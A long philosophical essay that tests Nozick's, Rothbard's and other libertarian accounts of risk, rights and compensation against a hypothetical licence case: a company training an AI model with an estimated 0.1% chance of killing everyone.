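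## Nozick's unresolved problem of risk

Honoré banned harmful use without saying how likely the harm has to be. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked how likely a rights-violating harm must be for the risk of it to violate rights too. He spent much of his fourth chapter on the problem but admitted he had no precise answer. The chapter is still relevant to the licence case because one of his examples is a factory owner in much the same position as the company.

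### Rights as side constraints

Nozick treated rights as "side constraints", or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize the total number of violations, even by committing some. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime will riot unless someone is punished. A utilitarian of rights would punish a man he knew to be innocent if the riot would violate more rights than the punishment. Under a side constraint nobody may do that, however many violations it would prevent. Nozick based side constraints on Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means.

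In the licence case, side constraints bind both the company and the regulator. If training the model crosses the woman's boundary, the company can't excuse it by pointing to the cures the model may find. But if training crosses nobody's boundary, a regulator who forces the company to stop seems to violate its owners' rights, and the lives at stake don't excuse that. Whether the regulator may stop the training therefore depends almost entirely on whether a 0.1% chance of death counts as a boundary crossing.

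The company's good intentions would not be enough to rule out using force to stop it. Nozick's ban on aggression doesn't forbid force against an innocent threat, such as a man thrown down a well who will land on you at the bottom, though Nozick left open how much force you may use.

### Fear as a reason to forbid

Nozick thought it legitimate to forbid acts that people fear even when they know they would receive full compensation, meaning enough to leave them no worse off. Fear was his main reason for rejecting a rule that a libertarian might be expected to accept, which would let people cross others' boundaries so long as they pay for the damage. A man who is told that somebody may break his arm and then pay him $500 more than full compensation will still be afraid. If assault were legal so long as attackers compensated their victims, many people would live in fear without ever being attacked,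 and no particular attacker would owe them anything for it.

He also objected that a system that lets people cross boundaries for a fee uses the victims as means, that no payment can make up for some injuries, and that even when one could, the person who causes the injury may be unable to afford it. The last two objections clearly apply to the licence case, where the injury is death and no company could afford the compensation.

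Nozick didn't want to forbid every boundary crossing without consent, because people would then face punishment for accidents. Consent can also be impossible or wildly impractical to get, as when the other person is somewhere in a jungle or has taken a vow of silence for six months in a monastery. In such cases he would sometimes allow a valuable act, with payment afterwards. The company might want to use this exception, since it can't realistically ask 8.2 billion people for permission, but Nozick limited it to acts that people do not fear.

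Fear is an unreliable test, as Nozick partly recognised. People may not fear a harm that is improbable enough, and those who grew up among random dangers might learn to ignore them. In a footnote he even wondered whether someone who imposes a risk could give people tranquillisers instead of money. It would be very odd if the company could gain the right to impose its risk by calming the public or by training the model in secret.

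One of Nozick's later examples suggests that fear can't be the whole explanation, and that something about the danger itself must also count. A man who consults tea leaves to decide whom to punish for violating his rights might do so only once in ten years, too seldom to frighten anybody much. Nozick thought that others could stop him anyway.

### Many small risks

Some acts do little harm individually but are dangerous when many people do them. Nozick observed that a mine or a railway may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette would, if the gun had enough chambers. A society can allow the railway and forbid the game because it values railways more, but he could not find anyone in a world without a state who was entitled to make that choice. In his view a group has only the rights that its members already had, and no individual has a right to decide which of his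 neighbours must stop. The people creating the risks could agree to limit themselves, perhaps by drawing lots for permits, but each would do better by staying out of the agreement while the others cut back.

*Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (Rabinowitz, 1978), a doctoral thesis on Nozick's book, shows how awkward this is with the example of a man who owns several factories that together frighten the neighbours. They tell him to reduce the danger or shut down, so he sells each factory to a different buyer. No single factory is dangerous enough to forbid, so the neighbours lose their protection even though they face the same risk as before.

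AI developers could exploit the same loophole. Ten models, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, carry about the same total risk as the one model in the licence case. If 1 in 10,000 were below the limit for a single act, ten companies could train one model each and nobody would have the right to stop any of them.

Rabinowitz would solve the problem with public rules that limit the total risk and bind everybody, including people who never agreed to them. Some special procedure, perhaps a democratic one, would select the rule-makers. Nozick rejected this kind of enforced cooperation, likening it to throwing a book into someone's house and then taking money for it. Rabinowitz thinks the comparison fails because the rules protect people from harm rather than giving them gifts. Someone who boards up an absent neighbour's storm-damaged windows can more plausibly ask for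 the cost of the boards. That seems right, and a licensing regulator is close to what Rabinowitz has in mind. But the regulator in the licence case doesn't need this argument, because a single model creates the whole danger.

### The threshold and the pin

Nozick first considered a single cut-off probability for all harms. This would treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bruise like a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so he turned to a version in which worse harms have lower cut-offs. An act violates a person's rights if

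*p* × *H* ≥ *t*

where *p* is the probability that the act harms her, *H* measures how bad the harm would be, and *t* is a fixed value that is the same for every act.

The difficulty is choosing *t*. An obvious candidate, the smallest harm that violates someone's rights when it is certain to happen, would be very low, because in the natural-rights tradition even stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If the theft of 10 cents sets *t*, and a death is priced at $10 million for illustration, then any risk of death greater than 1 in 100 million (10 cents divided by $10 million) violates the rights of the person exposed to it. If a penny sets *t*, the limit falls to 1 in a billion. On this view no theft is too small to violate rights, so *t* cannot be set anywhere above zero, and people could hardly drive, fly or heat their homes without violating someone's rights.

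In the licence case, the woman's expected loss is 1/1,000 of $10 million, or $10,000. That is 100,000 times the threshold set by the 10-cent theft. The company's model would be permitted only if the threshold were above $10,000, but then a thief could take $10,000 from the woman without violating her rights. He could also take $10,000 worth of the company's equipment, which a company that bases its case on ownership is unlikely to accept.

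Nozick concluded that it was difficult to imagine a principled way for the natural-rights tradition to decide which risks people may impose on others. That difficulty doesn't make the licence case hard to decide. Road crashes kill roughly 40,000 of 340 million Americans a year, or about 1 in 8,500. The company wants to expose each person on Earth to about eight times that risk with one model. If ordinary driving is hard to justify under a natural-rights theory, imposing this risk is much harder to justify.

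### Forbid, or permit and pay

Without a line, Nozick was left with three ways to treat a risky act:

1. Forbid it and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt.
2. Permit it, provided that the person responsible pays those whose boundaries it actually crosses.
3. Permit it, provided that the person responsible pays everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not it harms them.

Payment after the event is by far the easiest to administer, but it does little for someone who has died. Nozick thought that if nothing can make up for death, it might be next best to pay everyone who runs the risk. Rabinowitz points out that Nozick overlooked a fairer arrangement, in which everyone exposed gets a payment and anyone harmed gets a further one. Workers in dangerous jobs often want both higher wages and a right to claim if they are injured. In the licence case, any payment due after the disaster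 is worthless, so the practical choice is between forbidding the training and paying all 8.2 billion people beforehand, though it is unclear whether any company could do that.

Nozick also discussed a cheaper scheme from the law professor Charles Fried, who suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, since everybody gains the freedom to do the same. Nozick found this somewhat unfair, because a child who dies in an accident never gets the benefit enjoyed by the adult who caused it. The scheme would help an AI developer no more than Mack's appeal to elbow room did, because most people would never use the freedom they gained. It also covers only normal risks, and few people would call a 0.1% chance of human extinction normal.

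### The epileptic driver and the manufacturer

Forbidding risky acts can be unfair as well. Nobody can tell in advance whether an epileptic driver will hurt anyone, and he might drive all his life without doing so. If the law keeps him off the road, he has to pay for taxis or a chauffeur so that other people can feel safer. Nozick's principle of compensation therefore requires people who forbid an act that only might harm them to compensate those whom the ban disadvantages.

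Nozick argued that others may have a right to stop the epileptic from driving, but only on condition that they compensate him. He was responding to the objection that they either have a right to stop him, and so owe him nothing, or have no such right and should leave him alone.

The principle doesn't entitle everyone to compensation. A man who stops somebody from playing Russian roulette on him owes the player nothing. Nozick thought the same of neighbours who stop a manufacturer from using an efficient but very risky process that will be harmless if things go well. On whether they must make up his lost profits, he wrote, "Surely not." Almost everybody drives, so a person who can't is worse off than people normally are, whereas the manufacturer has lost only his most profitable option.

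The AI developer looks much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic driver. It too wants to use a dangerous process that will probably do no harm, and it has other profitable uses for its chips. But in both of Nozick's examples other people may forbid the act, and the remaining question is whether they have to compensate the person they stop. So the principle could at most entitle the company to compensation.

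Even a developer's claim to compensation is hard to settle, because it depends on which activities count as "normal". Nozick admitted that every act fits many descriptions. Russian roulette is a dangerous way of having fun, and the manufacturer's process is a dangerous way of earning a living. Training an AI model could likewise count as running a computer program, which millions of people do daily, or as building something that might kill everyone, which very few people do. Nozick had no general method for choosing between such descriptions. What counts as normal also changes over time. Hardly anybody drove in 1900. If companies someday train powerful models as routinely as people now drive to work, a developer could make a better claim to compensation even though its model was no safer.

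Nozick tried to avoid this problem by asking how badly off the ban leaves someone, instead of how to classify the act. If the dangerous process were a man's only way to earn a living, perhaps the neighbours should compensate him after all. A start-up with a single product might say that it is in this position, but its engineers could find other work and its investors could put their remaining money elsewhere. On this test the developer, like the manufacturer, is almost certainly owed no compensation.

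Rabinowitz objects that the principle makes permission to endanger others depend on wealth. Neighbours can close a rich man's factory without compensating him. If some very poor people used charitable donations to open an identical factory, the neighbours would have to pay them enough to lift them out of disadvantage in order to close it. The neighbours probably couldn't afford this, so they would have to live with the danger until the owners prospered. It seems wrong for a poor developer to have a better claim than a rich one to run the same dangerous model. Nozick could reply that wealth affects only who gets paid, and that the neighbours may forbid either factory. But a few neighbours with no money couldn't afford the compensation. The reply is better in the licence case, where everybody on Earth is a neighbour and a dollar each would raise $8.2 billion, although Rabinowitz argues that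 a state on Nozick's model could not tax people to collect it.

Rabinowitz also thinks Nozick cannot avoid a conclusion that almost everyone would reject. Any single person could forbid any act that exposes her to a risk of death and makes her afraid, as long as she compensates those she disadvantages. This would give a nervous pedestrian great power over traffic. The conclusion is much less absurd in the licence case. The woman could forbid the training herself and, since the company is no more disadvantaged than the manufacturer, she would owe it nothing. A regulator who refused the licence on her behalf would only be using a right she already had, which is all Nozick asked a state to do.

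### Other ways to draw the line

In another footnote, Nozick suspected that it was a mistake to look for a probability threshold for permissible risks. A better theory might sort risky acts by some other feature, and might permit one act while forbidding another with lower expected harm. He knew of no satisfactory theory of this kind.

Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, argues for a right against negligent, reckless or intentional impositions of risk, and a liberty to act in ways that don't impose risk in any of these ways. This has the advantage of letting careful people drive. The company has read the evaluators' estimate, so if it goes ahead it can't claim that it didn't know about the risk. But lawyers usually call a known risk reckless only when taking it is unjustified, so the theory still needs an account of which risks are justified.

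Other philosophers have recognised a right not to be exposed to risks of harm. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, gives David McCarthy and Song as examples. If people have such a right, the fourth premise of the company's argument is false, because exposing the woman to a 0.1% chance of death can wrong her even if she lives to be ninety. It is hard to stop such a right from forbidding everything else. McCarthy's theory takes account of how probable the various goods and harms are, which Warren strongly opposes. He has a point, because if large enough benefits can override the right, the company can cite the cures again, though it would then no longer be arguing from ownership.

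McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, is more pessimistic. He thinks Nozick's own argument can be answered, but that a different one shows that a morality based on rights, by its nature, can't handle risk satisfactorily. Martin Smith, whose 2024 abstract appears in PhilArchive's *Citations of Rights and Risk*, says many philosophers accept a right against risk even though attempts to spell it out run into notorious puzzles. He proposes to solve these puzzles by rethinking what risk is, instead of what rights are.

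If rights can't sort acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, they can't show that the company's risk is acceptable. Railton (1985) argues in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* that Lockean rights, long associated with laissez-faire, "present a different face" when applied to pollution. He doubts that they can give an adequate account of risk. A developer who appeals to Locke needs such an account, because the fourth premise is a claim about which risks violate rights.

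### Absolute rights and catastrophe

Some libertarians think that Nozick went wrong much earlier, when he let people forbid an act merely because it was risky. Warren, a philosopher at Stanford who sympathises with Rothbard, distinguishes three views:

- If rights are absolute, only a person's clear-headed and informed consent makes it permissible to cross her boundary.
- If they are bounded but absolute, there are exceptions when she can't consent (a doctor may treat an unconscious passenger on a plane), when a moral catastrophe is imminent, and when a crossing prevents a different one, as when someone cuts across a stranger's land to escape an axe murderer.
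- If they are restricted, there are further exceptions.

Warren argues that Nozick began with rights as boundaries and ended up with restricted rights, because he let people use force against someone whose conduct was risky but not aggressive. The company could likewise complain that the regulator proposes to use force against it although it has not yet crossed anyone's boundary.

Warren quotes Rothbard's warning that once a risky activity justifies force, "the sky is the limit". He also objects that Nozick allowed force when people don't know how reliable a procedure is, as well as when they know it to be dangerous. This objection is more serious for real AI regulation than for the invented licence case, where the regulator has an estimate from competent evaluators. A real regulator may want to refuse a licence because nobody knows what the model will do.

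In comments he sent to Warren, Eric Mack defends Nozick. He thinks one critic begs the question by insisting that compensation can never excuse a rights violation, because Nozick claimed that with compensation there is no violation to excuse. Warren accepts that Nozick never treated every boundary crossing without consent as a violation, but he still sees a tension, since the duty to compensate suggests that something questionable has happened. Warren also quotes the left-wing anarchist Robert Paul Wolff, who thought Nozick had to compromise somewhere because people who took absolute rights seriously would be "unable to lift a finger" for fear of encroaching on one another.

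The regulator could argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies overriding the company's rights. Nozick wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Unless training the model violates the woman's rights, the regulator needs such an exception. The threshold problem then returns, because the regulator has to explain how likely a catastrophe must be before it overrides the company's rights. Still, it is hard to see why somebody who would override those rights to prevent certain extinction should uphold them when the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 and the company loses only one use of its chips.

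Warren would rather do without most of these exceptions. He would let people defend themselves against an "aggressive action" in the everyday sense, without trying to define one by its probability of causing harm. An armed robber who tries to enter a house has begun such an action, but a group of known robbers who meet for pizza has not. Warren thinks this would permit killing a mad scientist to save the world, but he concedes that drunk driving and dangerous science experiments are not obviously aggressive actions. Training the model in the licence case is a dangerous science experiment, run by sane people who hope nobody will be hurt. To decide whether they may be stopped, Warren would need a more exact account of when aggression begins, which Rothbard tried to supply with his test of an overt act.

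## Rothbard on pollution and whether risk is aggression

In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), an article about smoke, noise and radiation, Rothbard tried to state exactly when a dangerous activity becomes aggression. His rules favour the company in the licence case far more than Nozick's theory does, since Nozick was willing to forbid some acts because they were risky.

### The rules applied to the licence case

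Rothbard argues that the law should forbid only physical invasion of someone's person or property. If Bob wins the woman Jim was about to marry, or a razor-blade maker loses its business to a rival with a better blade, the loser has no legal claim. In Rothbard's view, people have a right to the physical integrity of what they own but not to its market value. Under this rule, an AI company that put millions of people out of work would wrong nobody. But killing is a physical invasion, so the rule doesn't excuse a company whose model kills people.

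Rothbard's rule on when force may be used helps the company. He allowed force only against an overt act, meaning conduct that directly begins or immediately threatens an invasion. Smith may not shoot Jones for frowning at him across the street, even if Smith has an abnormal fear of frowns, but he may if Jones points a gun at him. Vague threats about the future are not enough, and neither is possessing a weapon. Rothbard took the test from the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who wrote that the act must go beyond preparation and be more than "risky". Training a model inside the company's own building looks like preparation at most.

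Rothbard knew that this rule makes people wait while they are in danger. He replied that life is always risky and that the law can only move risk from one person to another. If people have to wait for an attacker to act, they are in more danger from attackers but less from nervous neighbours who might shoot them by mistake. Rothbard's term for the danger each person must accept is the "proper burden of risk", which in the licence case would include the woman's 0.1% chance of death. He would let people pool their risks voluntarily through insurance.

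Rothbard holds that anyone who invades another's person or property must pay, however careful or sincere they were. In an 1896 case, a shopkeeper facing a riot shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help him. The appeal court excused the shopkeeper because his mistake was reasonable, but Rothbard would have made him pay. Under this rule, a developer couldn't defend itself by saying it had followed the best safety practice in the industry.

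Rothbard was much less strict about who else has to pay. He thought that only individuals act, not corporations, and that employers aren't responsible for wrongs they didn't order. He would let people sue drivers, but not car makers, over exhaust fumes. By the same reasoning, if a customer used an AI model to damage somebody's property, the victim could sue the customer but probably not the developer.

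The victim must also prove beyond a reasonable doubt, even in a civil case, that this defendant caused this injury, and statistics are not enough. Rothbard pointed out that many smokers never get lung cancer, and he denied that a higher rate of cancer among smokers proves that smoking caused any particular case. He accepted that people suing over air pollution would usually achieve very little. An estimate that the model will hurt someone in 1 case out of 1,000 falls far short of this standard of proof.

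Somebody who pollutes first can even acquire a right to continue. If an airport sends a certain level of noise over empty land, it gains an easement, a limited right over someone else's land, and people who later build houses there can complain only if the airport gets louder. A new airport among existing houses gains no such right. The AI company is in the position of the new airport, because the people it endangers were there first. It would have trouble extending the argument to people born later, because they didn't choose to move in and Rothbard thought that everyone owns their own body from the start.

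Rothbard himself concluded that if a building collapses, the builder should pay the people it injures, but that the state may not impose safety codes before any collapse. He considered every such regulation a criminal interference with property. On his view, the company doesn't need a licence, and a regulator who stops the training is the aggressor.

Rothbard's rules therefore probably permit the training, and anyone the model injured could sue afterwards. But he allowed only victims and their heirs to sue, so if the model killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a case.

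### Can risks be added up?

Rothbard also had a deeper reason for refusing to let the law reduce risk. He thought risk was subjective and unique to each person, so nobody could measure it, compare it between people or add it up. He considered "social risk" as meaningless as "social cost". If he was right, the expected toll of 8.2 million deaths in the licence case is meaningless.

This is plausible if it means that people mind the same danger to different degrees. A skydiver and a nervous flyer may feel very differently about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. But the chance doesn't depend on how they feel, and the insurers Rothbard approved of estimate such chances for a living. He could reply that insurers have records of many similar fires and car crashes, whereas nobody has trained this model before. That is a good reason to distrust the evaluators' figure, but it doesn't show that the danger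 has no size.

Refusing the licence lowers everyone's chance of dying because of this model, including that of the company's own staff, so the regulator doesn't need to add up or compare anything. The company loses some profit, but it doesn't take on the danger others escape, so the law here does more than move risk around. Rothbard could reply that people might die of diseases the model would have cured, but he would then be relying on the kind of social accounting he rejected.

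Rothbard's own remark that one group may not force another to assume its risks also counts against the company. He was writing about people who make others guarantee their incomes, but the remark fits a company that keeps the profits from a model while everyone else shares the danger.

### Is extinction a cost or a refutation?

A follower of Rothbard could accept that his rules permit a small chance of extinction. Rothbard wrote that usefulness must always give way to justice, and he held to this even when the result was inconvenient. In his earlier book *For a New Liberty*, he wanted courts to ban air pollution outright. *Libertarianism and Pollution* quotes him comparing complaints about the cost to industry with the complaint that abolishing slavery would make cotton more expensive to grow.

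Not all of his followers would go that far. Walter Block, an economist in Rothbard's tradition, imagined all-powerful Martians who would blow up the Earth if people adopted certain libertarian policies. According to economist Bryan Caplan's *Block's Epicycle* (Econlib, 2010), Block wouldn't recommend letting the Earth be destroyed. He recast libertarianism as a theory of whom to punish. On that version, it seems, a regulator might be right to stop the training as long as he accepted punishment afterwards, though it is strange for a theory to punish people for preventing the end of the world.

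Rothbard thought that courts should do nothing when it is unclear whether somebody is committing aggression. In a footnote, he quoted the anarchist Benjamin Tucker in support, but in the same quotation Tucker allowed force in doubtful cases when the need was "so imperative that we must use it to save ourselves". Rothbard never developed this possible exception. If he had accepted it, he would have had to say how great and how urgent a danger must be to justify force, which is the question his rules were meant to avoid.

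The licence case gives a strong reason to reject Rothbard's rules as a complete account of when people may use force, though it doesn't show that he contradicted himself. His alternative to safety inspections was to make builders pay when their buildings fell down. That is reasonable only if someone survives to collect the money, and in the licence case he would remove inspection without replacing it.

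Rothbard's rules on self-defence have a related problem. Once an attack has begun, he would let the victim treat it as deadly and use any force to stop it, and he approved of shooting looters. Under these rules, people would have to leave a dangerous model alone throughout its training, but could do almost anything to its operators once it broke into somebody else's computers. By then it might be too late to stop a model capable of killing everyone.

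### The same trouble with smoke

Rothbard has a similar difficulty with ordinary pollution. Caplan, in *Bet On It Book Club*, writes that the total ban in *For a New Liberty* seems to cover breathing and talking, since people breathe carbon dioxide on one another without asking. Rothbard's 1982 rules have nearly the opposite effect. If a million people pollute at once, they can all continue, because no victim can prove that any one of them caused her illness. Caplan concludes that Rothbard does well when right and wrong are clear but goes from one extreme to the other when they aren't.

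Risk has the same two extremes, since counting every risk as an invasion would forbid driving, while counting none would let the company train whatever it likes. Caplan asks what would be so awful about tradeable pollution permits. They may well be a good compromise for smoke, which people can measure and mostly survive, but it is harder to see how they would work for a danger of extinction.

In *Libertarianism and Pollution*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski criticises how Rothbard tried to avoid the first extreme. Rothbard said that radio waves cross everyone's boundaries but wrong nobody, because people can't sense them and they do no harm. Unless somebody proves that they cause illness, he thought, they don't interfere with anyone's enjoyment of their property. Zwolinski asks who is entitled to decide whether they interfere. Rothbard believed that value is subjective, so he had little basis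 for telling an owner who lies awake worrying about cancer that nothing is interfering with his enjoyment.

The woman in the licence case might lie awake worrying too. Rothbard could answer that he meant only interference people can see, hear or smell, which excludes worry. But an owner with absolute control over her property would surely decide for herself which intrusions to put up with. If libertarians let a court decide this for her, they can't object merely because a court also judges which risks are too great.

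### Weapons that cannot be aimed

Rothbard was far less tolerant of nuclear weapons. In his 1963 essay *War, Peace, and the State*, he argued that people may use violence against criminals but may never violate the rights of the innocent. He rejected the common conservative view that nuclear bombs differed from older weapons only in degree, because an archer or a rifleman can aim at the guilty alone, while a nuclear bomb kills everybody nearby. He objected to ordinary bombs dropped from aircraft for the same reason. He considered using such weapons, or threatening to use them, a crime against humanity, except in the rare case where everyone across a vast area was a criminal. According to a Mises Institute article, he supported nuclear disarmament while also defending the right to bear defensive arms.

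Later libertarians argued about whether a private person may own such a bomb without using it. The Voluntaryist's *From Slingshot to Nukes* extends ownership rights to nuclear weapons. Walter and Matthew Block argued in 2000 that merely possessing a nuclear weapon on Earth is aggression, though they would allow one on Jupiter. *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control* quotes Walter Block's explanation that settlers there would have gigantic landholdings, presumably so large that an explosion would harm only the owner.

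In *Property Rights and Gun Control* (2021), Tate Fegley and Łukasz Dominiak reject the Blocks' theory. They argue that it is no longer grounded in property rights and makes aggression depend on whether other people feel threatened. They add that it would also ban a number of conventional weapons. Block replies that property rights were always central to the theory, which is why the size of the landholdings matters.

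A model that might kill everyone resembles a nuclear bomb in that its operators couldn't confine the disaster to guilty people or to their own land, and even great distance might not protect everyone else. But Rothbard condemned using the bomb or threatening people with it. A nuclear bomb kills innocent people when it is used as its makers intended, whereas an AI company wants a model that writes software or designs medicines, and the model would kill people only if something went wrong. Rothbard's argument would condemn a model built to wipe out a city, but it doesn't clearly apply to an accident during training.

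The Blocks' argument comes closer. Suppose a man keeps a nuclear bomb in his basement and sincerely promises never to set it off. If he is still an aggressor, it must be because he endangers his neighbours, and the company endangers far more people. A libertarian who accepts this has a good reason to stop the training, but must give up the view that risk alone is never aggression. Few of the man's neighbours would consider him harmless, but someone who does can defend the company consistently.

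### Causes, intentions and aggressive acts

Some of Rothbard's followers think he was wrong to look only at physical events. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a German economist, argues in the Mises Institute's *Property, Causality, and Liability* that Rothbard's test covers too much and too little. If a man jumps out from behind a tree and a passing driver kills him, the driver has caused his death but has done nothing wrong. But an employer who knowingly sends a worker along a path to a hidden trap has only spoken, so Rothbard would have to acquit him. Rothbard would also have to acquit a husband who puts what he believes is poison in his wife's tea every day, if the pharmacist has sold him something harmless by mistake.

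Hoppe would therefore require fault, meaning intention or negligence. He follows Adolf Reinach, an early twentieth-century German philosopher, who imagined a man sending someone into a forest in the hope that lightning will strike the person he sends. The man isn't liable if he merely hopes, but he is liable if he has worked out which tree the lightning will hit and sends the victim there.

The developer knows more than the man who hopes for lightning, but it doesn't want anyone to die. If it went ahead despite the evaluators' warning and people were killed, Hoppe could call it negligent. His theory is less useful to the regulator before any disaster. The husband's case shows that there can be aggression without injury, but he was trying to kill someone. A careful developer might even do better under Hoppe's theory than under Rothbard's, because Hoppe leaves victims to bear the losses from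 pure accidents.

Kinsella and Tinsley (2004), in *Causation and Aggression*, also require intention, defining aggression as deliberately using some means, which can include other people, to invade another person's body or property. A terrorist who sends a letter bomb is a murderer even though an innocent courier delivers it and the victim opens it. They also imagine a man who uses a remote control to make a tank destroy his neighbour's house, not knowing that a hidden driver is carrying out his commands. They hold him just as responsible as if the tank had been empty.

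This example carries over easily to AI agents. Somebody who tells an agent to break into a hospital's computers is still to blame even if the agent worked out the details itself. But if the agent does something its operator never intended, Kinsella and Tinsley's theory gives much weaker grounds for blaming him. They describe negligence as only "partially" intentional and would reduce the penalty. For the licence case, their theory is therefore weaker than Rothbard's strict liability after a disaster and no stronger before one.

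Warren prefers the everyday notion of an "aggressive action", which would let people act earlier. It seems to cover more than Rothbard's overt act, since Warren applies it to Jordan Neely, who was unarmed but threatening passengers on a New York subway train when some of them restrained him. Warren also denies that uncertainty makes self-defence a judgement about risk. A householder can't be sure a robber's gun is real or loaded, but the robber has begun to attack either way.

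Warren's concession about drunk driving and dangerous experiments is a serious problem for anyone worried about AI accidents, because the everyday idea of aggression depends heavily on hostility, and a company that risks such an accident isn't hostile to anybody.

Suppose a man points a revolver with 1,000 chambers and a single bullet at the woman and starts to pull the trigger for fun. Rothbard and Warren would surely let her defend herself, although he is no more likely to kill her than the company is. So the low probability of harm doesn't protect the company. On Rothbard's theory, its good intentions don't protect it either, because strict liability doesn't depend on intent. Barnett at first required an intent to commit a crime, but he later withdrew this requirement and asked only whether the action constitutes a crime or tort. For a training run that might end in disaster, nobody can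 apply that test until the outcome is known. The remaining difference is that the man is aiming at the woman and the company isn't aiming at anyone, which is a poor reason to let the company go ahead when a disaster would kill her along with everybody else.

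## Whether a developer could pay for the right to impose the risk

A company that can't show that its risk wrongs nobody might offer to pay for imposing it. Nozick's third option was a payment to everyone exposed to a risk, whether or not it harmed them. This should appeal to libertarians because it replaces a ban with a price. But by offering to pay for permission to endanger people, a company concedes that owning its machines did not already give it that permission.

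### Consent or a price

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three rules the law can use to protect what a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, nobody may take it without the owner's consent, so she can name her price or refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying a price set by the state, even if the owner would have asked for more. Both rules can protect the same house, since a private buyer has to persuade the owner to sell, while a government that needs the land can force a sale. Inalienability forbids a sale even when both sides want it, as when the owner is drunk.

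Calabresi and Melamed also argue that the state cannot stay out of such conflicts. When the law excuses someone who has injured another person, the state still has to stop the victim's friends from taking compensation by force. Similarly, a government that lets the company train its model takes the company's side, because it will send police to keep frightened people out of the data centre.

The economist Ronald Coase had already raised the possibility that people could reach a good result by bargaining, whichever side the law favoured. Krier and Schwab, in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, credit his essay "The Problem of Social Cost" with introducing transaction costs, which include the cost of negotiating a deal. Suppose that Taney likes noise and his neighbour Marshall likes silence. Marshall can pay Taney to stop if Taney has a right to make noise, and Taney can pay Marshall to put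 up with the noise if Marshall has a right to silence. With no transaction costs, they will trade until neither can gain any more without making the other worse off. The amount of noise may still differ between the two cases, because whoever starts with the right is richer and can afford to demand a higher price for giving it up.

Bargaining over the risk fails whichever side holds the right, because one of the parties is everyone alive. If the company has the right to train its model, people would have to pool their money to pay it not to. Each of them would do better by letting the others pay, and a second company could then announce its own dangerous model to collect the same payment. If everyone instead has a right not to be exposed to the risk, the company needs the consent of all 8.2 billion people. It can't confine the danger to those who consent, so a single refusal would stop it,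 and the last person to agree could demand most of the profits.

The usual advice about choosing a rule doesn't help much in the licence case. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* summarises that advice as favouring property rules when losses are hard to value and bargaining is easy, and liability rules when losses are easy to value and bargaining is hard. Here the loss is hard to value, which favours a property rule, but bargaining is impossible, which favours a liability rule. A liability rule would still be better for the company, since it would at least let the company go ahead if it could pay.

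### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has argued that strict libertarians should want to charge AI developers for the risk they impose. In his view, people steal indirectly from others when they take risks they could never pay for, keep the gains and leave others with the losses. The ordinary remedy is liability insurance, which pools money from many people who each have a small chance of causing a large loss. This fails for extinction because nobody could ever make a claim, so an insurer would sell the policy cheaply. Soares therefore wants the developer to pay each person in advance for permission to risk their life. He calls this "apocalypse insurance", although it is closer to a fee.

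American regulators value a life at about $10 million, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview with a law professor at Touro University. At that price, a developer that imposed a 0.1% risk of death on everyone would owe $10,000 a person, or $82 trillion for 8.2 billion people. That is about eight months of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. Valuing each life at a tenth as much, because most people are poorer than Americans, still leaves a bill of $8.2 trillion.

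The full price is probably too low in one respect, because it compensates each person only for the risk to her own life. A woman who would accept $10,000 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying might refuse $100,000 if her children would die with her.

### Objections and Soares's replies

The premium depends on who estimates the probability. If the evaluators are wrong by a factor of ten, the correct premium could be $8.2 trillion or $820 trillion. Soares suggests using large prediction markets, in which people bet real money on future events, but nobody could collect a winning bet on extinction. He admits that assessing the risk raises big questions, but says he was stating a principle, not designing a scheme, and that the people setting the premium wouldn't have to agree with him exactly. If they took the danger nearly as seriously as he does, no developer could afford the premium.

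Some people would refuse any price. Soares points out that aeroplanes already fly over people's houses at some risk of crashing into them, and that a strict libertarian could ask for a very small payment in return. But someone who would take a few cents for that risk might not accept a 0.1% chance of death for any sum, especially if she is already rich. If Soares's payment is a voluntary trade, the developer may not impose the risk on her once she refuses. If the state sets the price and ignores her refusal, it is using a liability rule, as it does when it forces a landowner to make way for a railway, but her life has no market price as land does.

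Children can't agree to a price, and more than a quarter of the people alive are under eighteen. Calabresi and Melamed give incompetence as a reason for the law to forbid a sale. Parents accept risks for their children, such as car journeys, but usually for the child's benefit. People not yet born can't consent or receive the money, and Soares lists their claims among the questions he hasn't answered.

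No company has $82 trillion, and a company could hardly borrow it, because the lenders would be among the people it had to pay. It would have to offer those people a share of future gains instead. Soares would allow this in part, but one critic saw a large loophole. A company that planned to keep a tenth of the universe could promise to keep only 9%. On paper, the extra 1% would more than cover the bill, but the company would have paid nothing and the danger would be the same. However, refusing such promises might rule out a model with a small chance of killing everyone and an excellent chance of making everyone rich.

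Soares partly foresaw the problem. He doubts that the future is the developer's to give away. He also asks whether a developer should be able to borrow against everything its AI might produce or only against the difference it makes by building first, since a slightly safer group might deliver the same gains a little later. The narrower option seems right, and it would drastically shrink the company's offer. He agreed that the proposal was underspecified.

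Libertarians also have reason to be suspicious of charges for imposing risk because a government could charge people for anything it feared. People who believe God sends hurricanes to punish cities for homosexuality, for example, might want to charge gay couples for the damage. The charges could also be large for tiny risks. At $10 million a life, killing everyone alive would do $82,000 trillion of damage, so a man whose hobby had a 1 in 82 billion chance of doing this would owe $1 million, even though nobody can tell a chance that small from zero.

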